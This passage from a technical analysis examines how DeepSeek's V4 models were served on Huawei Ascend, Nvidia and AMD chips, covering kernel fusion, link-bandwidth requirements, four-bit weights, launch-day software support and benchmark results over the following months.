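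Earlier systems had also overlapped communication with computation, but less finely. Comet, for example, overlaps dispatch with Linear-1 and combine with Linear-2. To see why waves do better, suppose that dispatch takes 25 microseconds, Linear-1 takes 60, Linear-2 takes 30 and combine takes 50. These times are invented, but their proportions follow V4's design, in which Linear-1 involves twice as much arithmetic as Linear-2 and combine sends twice as many bytes as dispatch.

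| Schedule | Calculation | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage in turn | 25 + 60 + 30 + 50 | 165 |
| Comet's pairs | 60 + 50 | At least 110 |
| Five waves | 5 + 90 + 10 | 105 |
| Ten waves | 2.5 + 90 + 5 | 97.5 |

Comet pairs the longer transfer with the shorter multiplication, so the multiplication finishes first. With waves, any transfer can overlap with any multiplication, so the arithmetic units wait only for the first dispatch and the last combine. Using more, smaller waves shortens those waits, but very small waves would give the arithmetic units too little work at a time to run efficiently.

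For V4-Flash, DeepSeek calculated a theoretical speedup of 1.92 times from overlapping the stages instead of running them in turn. Shan and colleagues point out that the version without overlap must therefore spend almost half its time on communication. If computation takes one unit of time, communication must take 0.92, or 48% of the total. Overlap alone can at most double the speed.

In DeepSeek's tests, the fused kernel ran general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions, and reached 1.96 times on work that needs quick responses, such as serving agents or generating answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gives one set of figures for Nvidia and Ascend chips together, so the gain on Ascend could be at either end of the range. The highest figure is so close to 2 that the kernel probably saves time in other ways too, for instance by starting once instead of several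 times per layer.

At launch, DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of MegaMoE. In September it released Ascend versions of its kernel libraries, and in December it released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

### How fast the links need to be

DeepSeek also worked out how much link bandwidth a chip needs for communication to stay hidden. Let $C$ be the chip's peak speed in operations per second and $B$ its link bandwidth in bytes per second. If a layer requires $V_{\text{comp}}$ operations and $V_{\text{comm}}$ bytes of communication, the computation takes $V_{\text{comp}}/C$ seconds and the communication takes $V_{\text{comm}}/B$. The communication can hide completely if it takes no longer than the computation, which means

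$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}}$$

Both volumes are easy to count for one token and one expert. In V4-Pro, a token is a list of $h$ = 7,168 numbers at this point. An expert has three matrices with $h \times d$ entries each, two in Linear-1 and one in Linear-2, where $d$ = 3,072 is the expert's internal width. Each entry requires one multiplication and one addition, so the three matrices take $6hd$ operations. Dispatch sends $h$ numbers in FP8, at one byte each. Combine returns $h$ numbers in a 16-bit format, at two bytes each. That makes $3h$ bytes in total, and the condition becomes

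$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144 \text{ operations per byte}$$

Since $h$ cancels out, the limit depends only on the width of the experts. Wider experts do more arithmetic for every byte they receive. V4-Flash's experts are 2,048 wide, which gives a limit of 4,096 operations per byte, so it needs links 50% faster on the same chip.

For V4-Pro, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a bandwidth of 10¹⁵ / 6,144 bytes a second, or about 163 GB/s. The table shows the same calculation for the peak FP8 speeds of real chips.

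| Chip | Peak FP8 (PFLOPS) | Bandwidth needed for V4-Pro | Bandwidth needed for V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example chip | 1.0 | 163 GB/s | 244 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.92 | 150 GB/s | 225 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.80 | 130 GB/s | 195 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 326 GB/s | 488 GB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 5.0 | 814 GB/s | 1,221 GB/s |

The 950PR's published link speed is 2 TB/s, according to *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown*, an article on BestHub, a site that reposts Chinese technology writing. That is about 12 times what the example chip needs, or about six times if the figure adds both directions together, as chipmakers' figures often do.

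A chip with slower arithmetic needs less bandwidth because each multiplication takes longer, leaving more time for transfers. But the fused kernel can't speed up the arithmetic, so even with the communication hidden, a 950PR computes V4's expert layers at less than a fifth of a Blackwell's peak speed.

Slow links hurt performance more. If the example chip had links of only 100 GB/s, transfers would take 63% longer than the arithmetic, leaving the arithmetic units idle at least 39% of the time. This could easily happen if an operator spread the experts over servers connected by an ordinary network, since a 400-gigabit port carries only 50 GB/s. Huawei's supernodes avoid the problem by extending the fast links to many more chips than a single server holds.

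The condition is approximate because it uses peak speeds, which chips don't reach, and ignores the fixed delay before each message arrives. That delay matters most when batches are small. To reduce it, MegaMoE has each chip fetch tokens from the others, because having the sender deliver them and notify the receiver takes too long on current hardware.

DeepSeek concluded from the formula that chip designers should aim for the balance point instead of adding bandwidth without limit, because bandwidth beyond that point brings diminishing returns. It also asked for more power headroom, because a fully fused kernel uses the arithmetic units, memory and links heavily at the same time, and the chip may have to slow down to stay within its power limit.

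The 950PR's spare link bandwidth has other uses, such as moving KV caches from prefill chips to decode chips.

### TileLang and what porting still costs

MegaMoE covers only the expert layers. DeepSeek says a straightforward version of the rest of V4 would have used hundreds of small PyTorch operations. The company replaced most of them with a smaller set of fused kernels written in TileLang.

In TileLang, the programmer describes how to divide the data into tiles and what to do with each one. The compiler works out details such as where to keep each tile in memory. In principle, a different compiler can turn the same description into a kernel for another company's chips, whereas a CUDA kernel is written for Nvidia chips.

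DeepSeek also improved the TileLang compiler. It moved the checks that run before each kernel out of Python, which cut the time they take from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one. It also added Z3, a program that can prove statements about whole numbers, so the compiler can determine which optimizations are safe. Most of the kernels' bookkeeping consists of calculating positions in memory, and the compiler may have to determine, for example, whether two calculations can ever give the same position.

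A worked example from Huawei's CANN project, published on the code-hosting site GitCode, gives an idea of how much work remains. It runs V4-Flash on an A3 machine, which uses 910C chips. The engineers had to:

- replace DeepSeek's TileLang kernels with versions for TileLang-Ascend, a separate edition of the language for Huawei's chips
- convert the model's weights to a 16-bit format
- rewrite an operation that depended on a library for GPUs
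- change how the attention layers were divided among the processors.

The engineers then used PyTorch's compiler to fuse some of the remaining small operations. This cut the time for the part of mHC that mixes the model's four running lists after each layer from 30 microseconds to 7.5. Total kernel time for a typical step fell by about 20%, from 49.8 to 39.5 milliseconds. The starting point already included the TileLang-Ascend kernels, so the 20% doesn't count any gain from switching to them. These totals don't indicate how fast a real service would run, because they leave out communication between chips and the engineers warn that their way of dividing the model isn't best practice.

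Shan and Patel found that the 950PR pairs each matrix core with two vector cores, which handle simpler operations. They also found that versions of the 950 differ in core count and cache size. Kernels may therefore need retuning even between versions of the same chip.

Some of V4's most important kernels, including the published MegaMoE, don't use TileLang. DeepSeek also wrote attention kernels to make V4 "batch-invariant", meaning that a token produces exactly the same output wherever it falls in a batch. One of these kernels relies on a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets a group of cores share their fast memory. An Ascend version has to achieve the same result another way.

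Other chipmakers' experience also suggests that TileLang is more a starting point than a finished port. Cambricon wrote its kernels for V4's attention in its own programming language, BangC, according to BestHub's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*. AMD's engineers used TileLang to replace slow fallbacks for attention, then moved one of the main kernels to Triton, another language, a few weeks later.

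### Four-bit weights

DeepSeek released V4's experts, which hold most of the model's parameters, in MXFP4. In this format every 32 4-bit values share an 8-bit scale, so each value takes 4.25 bits on average. At that rate 1.6 trillion parameters would take 850 GB, close to V4-Pro's download size of 865 GB. In FP8 the model would be nearly twice as large.

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits can make it noticeably worse. DeepSeek avoided this by having V4 adapt to the rounding during post-training:

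1. The training software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each expert's parameters.
2. At every step, it rounds the copy to FP4 and then converts the result to FP8 for the calculations.
3. It works out corrections using the rounded parameters but applies them to the 32-bit copy.

The model therefore learns with the same rounding errors it will have in use. DeepSeek used the actual FP4 weights to generate answers for reinforcement learning, so the model behaved in training as it would for customers.

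Converting the weights from FP4 to FP8 loses no information. An FP4 number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. DeepSeek's FP8 numbers have four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so they can represent every FP4 value and cover a much wider range. But DeepSeek's FP8 format has only one scale for each block of 128 by 128 values, while MXFP4 divides the same block into 512 groups, each with its own scale. FP8's extra exponent bits can make up for the differences between these scales if they aren't too far apart, and DeepSeek checked that V4's weights meet this condition.

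The main benefit of FP4 in V4 is lower memory use. The expert layers multiply FP4 weights by FP8 inputs, which DeepSeek says is no faster on existing hardware than multiplying FP8 by FP8. The 950PR's advertised FP4 speed of 1.78 PFLOPS therefore doesn't apply to these layers as DeepSeek designed them. But the chip reads half as many bytes for each expert as it would with FP8, which is valuable in decode. The indexer, which selects the relevant parts of a long text, multiplies FP4 by FP4, so it can benefit from the chip's faster FP4 circuits.

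How well the published weights suit a chip depends on the chip's generation. The Ascend 950 chips support FP8 and MXFP4. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H20 made for China, support FP8 but not FP4. On Hopper, operators can convert the experts to FP8 without loss or use kernels that keep the weights in MXFP4 and calculate in FP8. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) includes the second option among its set-ups.

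The Ascend 910B and 910C support neither format, so their users have to choose between memory and accuracy. A 16-bit version keeps the original values but needs about 570 GB for V4-Flash and 3.2 TB for V4-Pro. Converting V4-Flash to 8-bit integers reduces it to about 280 GB, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a deployment guide from the Chinese software company Alauda, which tested this version on 16 910B chips. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* describes a version with 4-bit weights that takes about 151 GB, which the company tested on eight 910B chips.

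Integers are a poor match for V4's original formats because they are evenly spaced, while floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. Suppose the largest value in a block is 127. 8-bit integers would be spaced 1 apart, so anything smaller than 0.5 would become zero. DeepSeek's FP8 format would round 127 to 128, because its values are 8 apart in that range, but it could also represent values as small as 0.002. Converting to integers can therefore round many small values to zero when a block contains a few very large ones. This is why Huawei's engineers had to test R1's accuracy so thoroughly after converting it for the 910C.

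### What ran on launch day

Huawei announced support for V4 on its A2 systems with 910B chips, its A3 systems with 910C chips, and its new 950 line. At least seven other Chinese chipmakers announced Day-0 support, according to TrendForce.

| Chipmaker | Hardware or software | Models supported |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend A2, A3 and 950 | Pro and Flash |
| Cambricon | vLLM, with code on GitHub | Pro and Flash |
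| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 card with FlagOS software | Pro and Flash |
| Hygon | DCU accelerators | Not specified |
| MetaX, Kunlunxin, T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX | Various | Flash |

Shan and colleagues give a shorter list, with only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supporting V4 on the first day. But they don't discuss the smaller Chinese chipmakers and probably didn't test their chips. Cambricon published its code and Moore Threads published ready-to-run software, so outsiders could at least check the two companies' claims. Either way, this is a large change from V3 and R1, which only CUDA supported on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues.

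Huawei's "support" for V4 meant very different things on different chips. Chow and Chen reported that Huawei claimed "day zero" adaptation for both the 950PR and the 950DT on its launch-day livestream. The 950DT was still months from going on sale. For the A3, Huawei also offered a reference training implementation to help companies fine-tune V4, according to Leci Zhang's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (2026). Fine-tuning is a much smaller job than pre-training.

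Customers who used vLLM on older Ascend chips got less than the announcement suggested. According to an early guide for the vLLM plug-in, it "temporarily only supports" V4-Flash, and only in a version converted to 8-bit integers. That version fits on one server with eight 910Bs or eight 910Cs. The guide's sample commands also limit the context to 65,536 or 131,072 tokens, far below the million that V4 can handle, although these limits may just be a precaution. A later vLLM guide covers V4-Pro, with weights converted to 4 bits. This version needs two servers of 910Cs or four of 910Bs, about 2 TB of memory in either case.

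Huawei could truthfully announce support for V4-Pro on the older chips if its own software ran the model, even though the vLLM plug-in did not yet. But many customers would have wanted to use a standard program like vLLM, and they had to wait longer for V4-Pro.

### Speed figures for the 950

The reported speeds for V4 on the 950 are hard to interpret without knowing which model was run and how long the prompts were. BestHub's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape* gives 10 to 20 milliseconds per token and 4,700 tokens a second per card. If both figures come from the same test, each card was serving between 47 and 94 users at once. V4-Flash needs about 26 billion operations per token, so producing 4,700 tokens a second would take 13% of the 950PR's peak FP8 speed. The same rate with V4-Pro would take 50%, which would be remarkably high for decode.

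BestHub probably calculated the prefill speeds in its cost comparison from chip specifications, although it presents them as a real-world benchmark. It gives 70,700 tokens a second for Nvidia's H100, 35,700 for the 950PR and 28,600 for the 910C, almost exactly in proportion to the chips' advertised peak speeds. To reach the 950PR figure, V4-Flash would have to run at 93% of the peak the article gives for that chip, but the best individual kernels that Zuo and colleagues measured on the 910C reached only 83%. V4-Pro would have to run at three and a half times the 950PR's peak.

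Huawei published its own benchmark figures with a CANN optimization guide on launch day, and Shan and colleagues explain the unusual way it measured them. V4 can draft several tokens ahead and then check them together, so one decode step may produce more than one token. The number of drafted tokens that pass the check depends on the text, so Huawei reported the time per step and left users to calculate the time per token from their own acceptance rate. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, each token takes 10 milliseconds when the step produces three tokens, and 12 when it produces an average of 2.5. Shan and colleagues considered this an elegant solution, since a benchmark with easily predicted text can otherwise make a chip look faster than it will be for customers.

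SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* reports that V4-Flash took 50 milliseconds per token on A3 cards, which use the older chips. That is 20 tokens a second for each user. The tests used eight or 16 cards, 8-bit integers, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. This speed is comfortably faster than most people read, but slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens to finish a job.

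### A trace of V4 on the 950DT

The most detailed public evidence of how V4 ran on Huawei's new chips is a trace that Shan and colleagues published and analysed in June. It records what each part of the chip was doing at each moment during three decode steps on the 950DT, with the model spread over 16 processes. They identify the model as V4-Flash in the text but as V4-Pro in the heading above it. If it was V4-Flash, each process would have held 16 of the 256 experts in every layer.

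Besides its matrix and vector cores, the 950 has a communication engine and a small general-purpose processor. Huawei's software divides the model's work into several streams, or queues of operations, which can run at the same time if they need different parts of the chip. It also controls how many matrix and vector cores each operation gets, so operations running together don't compete for them.

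The trace shows that this let the chip run each layer's shared expert, which every token uses, entirely while it was busy with the other experts. The compression step in one type of attention layer could also run entirely alongside other work.

Huawei also uses the AI chip's general-purpose processor to plan V4's sparse attention. Before the attention can run, software must decide which core will handle which part of each user's text. This involves many small decisions that suit neither matrix nor vector cores, and sending them to the server's main processor would cause delays. The chip makes the plan once per decode step, while doing other work, and reuses it in later layers.

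The trace also indicates that Huawei's launch-day software handled the expert layers differently from MegaMoE. Dispatch and combine appear as two separate operators, both from a family that Huawei introduced in 2024 to merge communication with computation. This is coarser than fusing all four stages into one kernel, so DeepSeek's measured speedup may not apply to the software that Huawei's customers received. The company could have been using a better version privately. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek had served part of its own API traffic on Huawei's chips since launch day.

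The trace supports Shan and colleagues' favourable view of Huawei's launch-day software, but it shows only how well the software kept the chip busy. A well-organized program on a slower chip can take longer to run than a poorly organized one on a faster chip. Shan and colleagues left the comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 for a later article.

### Whether V4 was designed for Chinese chips

Some commentators claimed that V4 was designed for Chinese chips, not just that it worked well on them. The blogger Digital Life Kha'Zix, translated by ChinaTalk, called it "from top to bottom, a model designed for domestic chips", citing MXFP4, TileLang and MegaMoE.

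DeepSeek's choice of the MXFP4 number format is some evidence that it designed V4 with Huawei's chips in mind. MXFP4 is an open 4-bit standard, and choosing it over Nvidia's own 4-bit format, which only Nvidia chips support, made V4 easier to run on Huawei's Ascend 950. But MXFP4 also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI355X, and it doesn't run directly on the 910B or 910C, the Ascend chips that most of Huawei's customers had in April. A lab designing only for the Chinese chips already in use would more likely have released an 8-bit integer version.

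TileLang also makes it easier to leave Nvidia, which may be why DeepSeek adopted it. But DeepSeek says that TileLang let it try out new kinds of attention quickly, which would have been useful even if it had never intended to use another maker's chips. DeepSeek still used Nvidia's chips as its point of reference, adjusting the compiler so that TileLang kernels could match its hand-written CUDA bit for bit.

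The argument based on MegaMoE is the weakest of the three. The kernel mainly helps chips whose links to other chips are slow relative to their computing speed, and by DeepSeek's formula the 950 has more link bandwidth than it needs. DeepSeek's H800s fit that description better, because Nvidia had slowed their links to comply with US export rules. On launch day, LMSYS was using MegaMoE and DeepSeek's TileLang kernels for mHC to serve V4 on Nvidia's chips.

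V4's compressed attention doesn't settle the question either, because it saves memory on any chip.

Shan and colleagues claim more modestly that DeepSeek designed V4 "in part" for inference on Ascend, which fits the evidence better. DeepSeek tested its most important new kernel on Huawei's hardware before the release and chose a number format that Huawei's next generation of chips could use. Both choices made V4 more portable without making it worse on Nvidia's chips. If DeepSeek had a particular Chinese chip in mind, it was probably the 950, which Huawei had barely begun to ship.

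## How V4 ran on Nvidia and AMD chips after release

Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies predicted in February that DeepSeek's decision would have a "minimal" effect on Nvidia and AMD. His main reason, as quoted by Reuters, was that most enterprises don't run DeepSeek's models. He also said that AI coding tools had cut tuning time from months to weeks, which supports his forecast because a chipmaker that tunes quickly loses less by starting late.

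In benchmarks, V4 ran well on Nvidia's main data-centre chips from the first day. It was at first too slow to use on AMD's MI355X, and AMD's engineers needed about four weeks to make it reasonably fast. These benchmarks don't measure how many enterprises wanted V4.

### The InferenceX benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. It repeatedly tests the same chips as their software improves and records two speeds. Throughput is the number of tokens a chip processes per second across all users, which largely determines the cost per token. Interactivity is the number of tokens each user receives per second.

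Operators can trade speed per user for throughput per chip by changing how many users share the chips. On 21 May, a server with eight MI355Xs gave a single user 57 tokens a second, at a throughput of 59 tokens a second per chip. With 256 users, throughput rose to 2,256 tokens a second per chip, but each user's speed fell to 9.4 tokens a second.

SemiAnalysis's spring tests of V4 used requests with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The throughput figures evidently count both. A single user who gets 57 output tokens a second from eight chips accounts for about 7 per chip. Adding eight input tokens for each output token brings the total to about 64, close to the recorded 59. A throughput of 2,256 tokens a second therefore means about 250 tokens of output and 2,000 of input.

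Shan and colleagues list OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and the vLLM and SGLang projects among the benchmark's supporters. CoreWeave lent two racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the V4 tests when SemiAnalysis's own cluster was down. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD help with the settings for their own chips, so the results partly reflect how much work each company has put in, which suits a test of software readiness.

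The workload is short for a model that can handle a million tokens. It also leaves out the reuse of earlier text, which is common when a coding agent sends successive requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes fixed lengths as an inaccurate way to measure real workloads, but still a useful baseline for chips and kernels.

### Release day on Nvidia's chips

vLLM and SGLang could both run V4-Pro in its original number formats on Nvidia's chips as soon as DeepSeek released it. Shan and colleagues found that most of the published settings, especially those for the newer B200 and B300, worked without major problems. vLLM and Nvidia soon added settings for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, with prefill and decode on separate chips. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the rack did up to five times as well as a B200 at lower speeds per user.

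vLLM first supplied its V4 code as a special download, then added it to the main version on 27 April, according to *[Feat] DeepSeek V4 Rebased* (ivanium, 2026), the request to merge it. Even then, V4-Flash produced gibberish on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. Tony Liu, an outside developer, traced the fault to three lists of supported chips that omitted the Spark's generation.

LMSYS also tested an unnamed rival open-source engine and could not get it to answer prompts of 200,000 tokens or more. LMSYS said it might have missed the right settings, and it has an interest in making its own engine, SGLang, look good. SGLang slowed by less than 10% between 4,000 and 900,000 tokens of context, from 199 to 180 tokens a second on B200s.

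Nvidia's launch-day figures relied on this open-source work. Nvidia cited an InferenceX result of more than 150 tokens a second per user on the GB200 rack, and used vLLM's release-day settings for its own test of the B300. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*, reads Nvidia's chart as showing almost 3,500 tokens a second per chip and attributes that figure to the GB300, but Nvidia identified the chip as the B300 in its post.

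### The fault in TensorRT-LLM

Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, was not ready for V4-Pro. Its fused kernel for mHC, which mixes the lists of numbers that represent each token, was hard-coded for lists of 4,096 numbers, and a check stopped the program with an error if a list had any other length. V4-Flash uses lists of 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses lists of 7,168.

According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers ran into this error and removed the check without adding support for the longer lists. The program then ran V4-Pro without crashing, but it passed lists of 7,168 numbers to a kernel built for 4,096. This corrupted the model's internal state and made its answers invalid. Users who knew to switch off the fused kernel could avoid the problem.

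SemiAnalysis's staff narrowed down the problem on the ninth day after release. They wrote the fix themselves, and Nvidia approved it a few days later.

With early access, Nvidia's engineers would probably have encountered the error weeks before the launch. When they did encounter it, their response hid a failure that had been obvious. They had the full weights for more than a week afterwards and did not notice the bad output. The lack of early access didn't cause their mistake, though more time would have given them more chances to catch it.

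The fault also did little harm, because Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang instead. By June, TensorRT-LLM outperformed both when serving many users at once, though it tended to fall behind at higher speeds per user.

### Release day on AMD's MI355X

Shan and colleagues found only one working way to run V4-Pro with SGLang on the MI355X on release day, an unfinished contribution from AMD's engineers. It couldn't load the original weights, which had 4-bit experts, so SemiAnalysis used a version converted to FP8.

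SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* gives the measurements from 25 April. With eight users, each received 2.4 tokens a second, and throughput was 20.4 tokens a second per chip. A 1,024-token answer would have taken seven minutes with eight users and 18 minutes with 64.

The chips could have gone much faster. Eight MI355Xs can together read 64 terabytes a second from memory. Even if the eight users needed entirely different experts, producing one token for each would require reading at most about 400 GB of FP8 weights, which takes 6 milliseconds. The measured time was 411 milliseconds. Fallback kernels probably accounted for most of the difference, since the attention layers were running on general PyTorch operations. SGLang also spent about half an hour at startup compiling kernels for the expert layers.

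AMD's serving program, ATOM, responded faster but could serve only one user at a time, because its code had room for a single user's KV cache. In AMD's kernel library, AITER, a fused kernel for the expert layers didn't work on the MI355X and an mHC kernel crashed, so ATOM had to use slower substitutes for both.

### AMD's first 26 days

AMD's engineers quickly improved V4-Pro's performance. The table tracks its performance with SGLang on a server with eight MI355Xs. The last column compares throughput at the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis estimated these figures by interpolating between its measurements.

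| Date | Weights | Highest throughput per chip (tokens/s) | Speed per user at that point (tokens/s) | Throughput per chip at 10 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | FP8 | 67 | 0.9 | Not reached |
| 2 May | FP4 | 500 | 3.6 | 169 |
| 4 May | FP4 | 615 | 4.5 | 328 |
| 10 May | FP4 | 1,503 | 6.1 | 1,208 |
| 21 May | FP4 | 2,256 | 9.4 | 2,162 |

The gains came almost entirely from replacing fallback code with proper kernels. By 2 May, SGLang could use the 4-bit expert weights, which halved the data the chips had to read for each expert. New TileLang kernels handled attention and the indexer. By 4 May, the engineers had fused V4's compression step with other decode operations.

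The next large gain came from AITER's repaired mHC kernels, which run in every layer, and from a Triton kernel that finds the cache entries that hold each user's most recent tokens. With the mHC kernels, the MI355X overtook Nvidia's older H200 for the first time at lower speeds per user. The final jump, around 19 May, came from moving attention from TileLang to Triton and adding a new kernel for the 4-bit experts, written in FlyDSL, another kernel language.

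SemiAnalysis's headline is that throughput rose 110-fold in 26 days, from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip. This is an awkward comparison, because the first figure is for eight users and the second is for 256. Between the highest throughput on each date, the gain is 33-fold. With the same number of users on both dates, it ranges from 14-fold to 19-fold:

| Users | Throughput per chip, 25 April | Throughput per chip, 21 May | Gain |
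|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.4 | 348 | 17 times |
| 32 | 42.0 | 812 | 19 times |
| 64 | 67.4 | 960 | 14 times |

Even the smallest of these gains is very large for an unchanged chip. With eight users, the answer that had taken seven minutes now took about 25 seconds.

But AMD's customers could not get this performance from the standard version of SGLang. SemiAnalysis ran all the tests on a separate branch with AMD's changes. The main version gained basic support for V4-Pro on AMD's chips on 18 May, but without most of the new kernels. SemiAnalysis expected it to be about ten times slower than the branch. vLLM progressed even more slowly on AMD's chips.

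### The gap with Nvidia

AMD also received several important features later than Nvidia. The dates below are when each feature was working with V4-Pro, according to SemiAnalysis's records or those of the projects themselves.

| Feature | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights with 4-bit experts | Release day | 2 May |
| Drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together | 27 April | About four weeks after release |
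| Prefill and decode on separate servers | At or near release | Not working by early June |
| Support in an engine's main version | 27 April (vLLM) | 18 May (SGLang, basic support only) |

On 22 May, SemiAnalysis put the B200's throughput at about five times the MI355X's when each user received between 15 and 30 tokens a second. Its figures support that only at the upper end of the range. It reported that the B200 peaked at about 3,500 tokens a second per chip. The B200's throughput was therefore at most 5.4 times the MI355X's at 30 tokens a second per user, where the MI355X produced 653 tokens a second, and at most 2.8 times at 15, where it produced 1,272.

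SemiAnalysis blamed software for the gap, and the chips' specifications support this explanation. The MI355X has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, 60% more memory and 12% more peak computing speed. The B200 leads only in the speed of the links between chips within a server, at 900 GB/s against 576 GB/s, and SemiAnalysis considered this a smaller factor than the kernels.

Nvidia's B200 also got faster while AMD was trying to catch up. Between release day and 5 June, its output with vLLM rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt, at 50 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis allows 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, including its share of the data centre's overhead, so output per chip rose from about 650 to 1,085 tokens a second. The power didn't change, so the gain came from software.

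Performance improved more on newer Nvidia chips. SGLang's throughput on the B300 tripled in less than a week, largely because of DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel. On the GB300, it rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip between April and June, at about 50 tokens a second per user, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*.

For the GB300, SGLang's developers added an option to use 4-bit inputs to the expert layers instead of the 8-bit inputs in DeepSeek's design, so the chip could use its faster FP4 circuits. PyTorch reports a negligible loss of accuracy. SGLang's developers also spread decode over 16 chips instead of eight.

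In June, AMD (2026) reported that its MI355X with ATOM matched or beat Nvidia's B200 and B300 with vLLM on throughput per chip at most speeds per user. InferenceX had not yet accepted the results into its records, and Shan and colleagues wrote the same month that ATOM had no production customers.

### The August results

In August, SemiAnalysis switched to a more realistic test for V4-Pro called AgentX, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions, beginning with 393 from its own staff. In the V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Much of the input repeats earlier requests, so a system has to store and retrieve old KV caches as well as compute quickly.

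AMD did much better than it had in May. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that before 21 August, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar, judged by the time to complete a whole request. Nvidia and Inferact, the company founded by vLLM's developers, then improved vLLM, which put the B200 ahead.

The MI355X tied with only one combination of Nvidia chip and software, and was already behind the B200 with SGLang and the B300 with vLLM. The measure also depends on what each chip costs to own and run, so a tie doesn't mean equal speed. AMD's chip was closest to Nvidia's when serving few users quickly. It fell behind at high throughput, where Quilici and colleagues thought its kernels for spreading work over several chips needed improvement.

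vLLM (2026) reported in September that it had reached 130,000 tokens a second per chip with V4-Pro on AgentX. This can't be compared with the spring figures in the thousands, because the total presumably includes the many input tokens whose KV cache the chip already had.

### How the open-source engines were ready

V4's good start on Nvidia chips depended on vLLM and SGLang, whose developers very probably had help from DeepSeek before the launch. The developers could also reuse a lot of existing software for Nvidia's chips, some of it public.

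DeepSeek had published several of the necessary kernels in its *DeepGEMM* library on 16 April, eight days before V4. They included MegaMoE, a kernel for multiplying 8-bit inputs by 4-bit weights, and a 4-bit version of the indexer. Engineers at Nvidia or AMD could have learned a lot about V4's design from them, but the kernels were all for Nvidia's chips, so AMD's engineers would still have had to write their own versions.

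SGLang's developers also used an expert-layer kernel from Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, which they got through the FlashInfer library. They changed the layout of V4's weights to fit it instead of writing a new kernel. So Nvidia's earlier work helped V4 run on release day even though Nvidia's own serving program failed. AMD's engineers didn't have this advantage because the equivalent kernel in AITER was broken on the MI355X.

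It isn't clear whether Nvidia's engineers saw any of the V4 code before the release. Nvidia offered a packaged version of the model on release day, and Shan and colleagues thank Nvidia's engineers for their "Day 0 support" of the benchmark, while they thank AMD's for "Day X support". Both facts are consistent with either early knowledge of V4 or a few hours of work with vLLM's and SGLang's code after it became public. Neither project's launch post mentions sharing code with Nvidia in advance.

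The open-source engines kept this role with DeepSeek's next model. In September, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) announced release-day support and reported tests on Nvidia's H200 and GB300.

### How much the lack of early access mattered

DeepSeek reportedly gave neither Nvidia nor AMD early access to V4, yet V4-Pro worked well on Nvidia's chips and barely worked on AMD's. The lack of early access alone therefore can't explain AMD's bad start. It may have hurt AMD more because AMD's software was weaker to begin with. Nvidia could rely on two outside engines written mainly for its chips, while AMD's engineers had to do much of the work themselves after the launch.

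AMD also had problems unrelated to DeepSeek. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's software teams lacked stable clusters for development and automated testing. Even with 8,000 more chips due in 2026, AMD would have less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development. AMD's managers had also taken clusters from the vLLM team, which may help explain why vLLM lagged behind SGLang on AMD's chips.

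Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released after V4, is a rough point of comparison. According to Quilici and colleagues, K3 worked with vLLM on the MI355X on release day for short, single requests. AMD's kernels failed on long conversations, and vLLM was unusable for those for the first week. So AMD could have serious launch trouble with another lab's model too, though K3 started better than V4. It isn't known whether AMD had an early copy of K3, and AMD's software had generally improved by then.

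The B200 also did badly on K3 at first, and the MI355X beat it. K3 doesn't fit on one B200 server, and vLLM could not yet split a model across servers in stages while also drafting tokens ahead (speculative decoding). A new model can therefore expose a gap in the software for Nvidia chips too.

AMD's progress after the launch gives a rough idea of how much early access might have helped. Huawei had V4 at least eight weeks before the release. If AMD had received it at the same time and worked as fast as it did after the launch, it could have reached its 21 May performance well before launch day. On that assumption, AMD's customers went without decent performance for about four weeks because AMD had no early access. After that, performance would have stayed up to 26 days behind where it could have been, until AMD had made the easy improvements.

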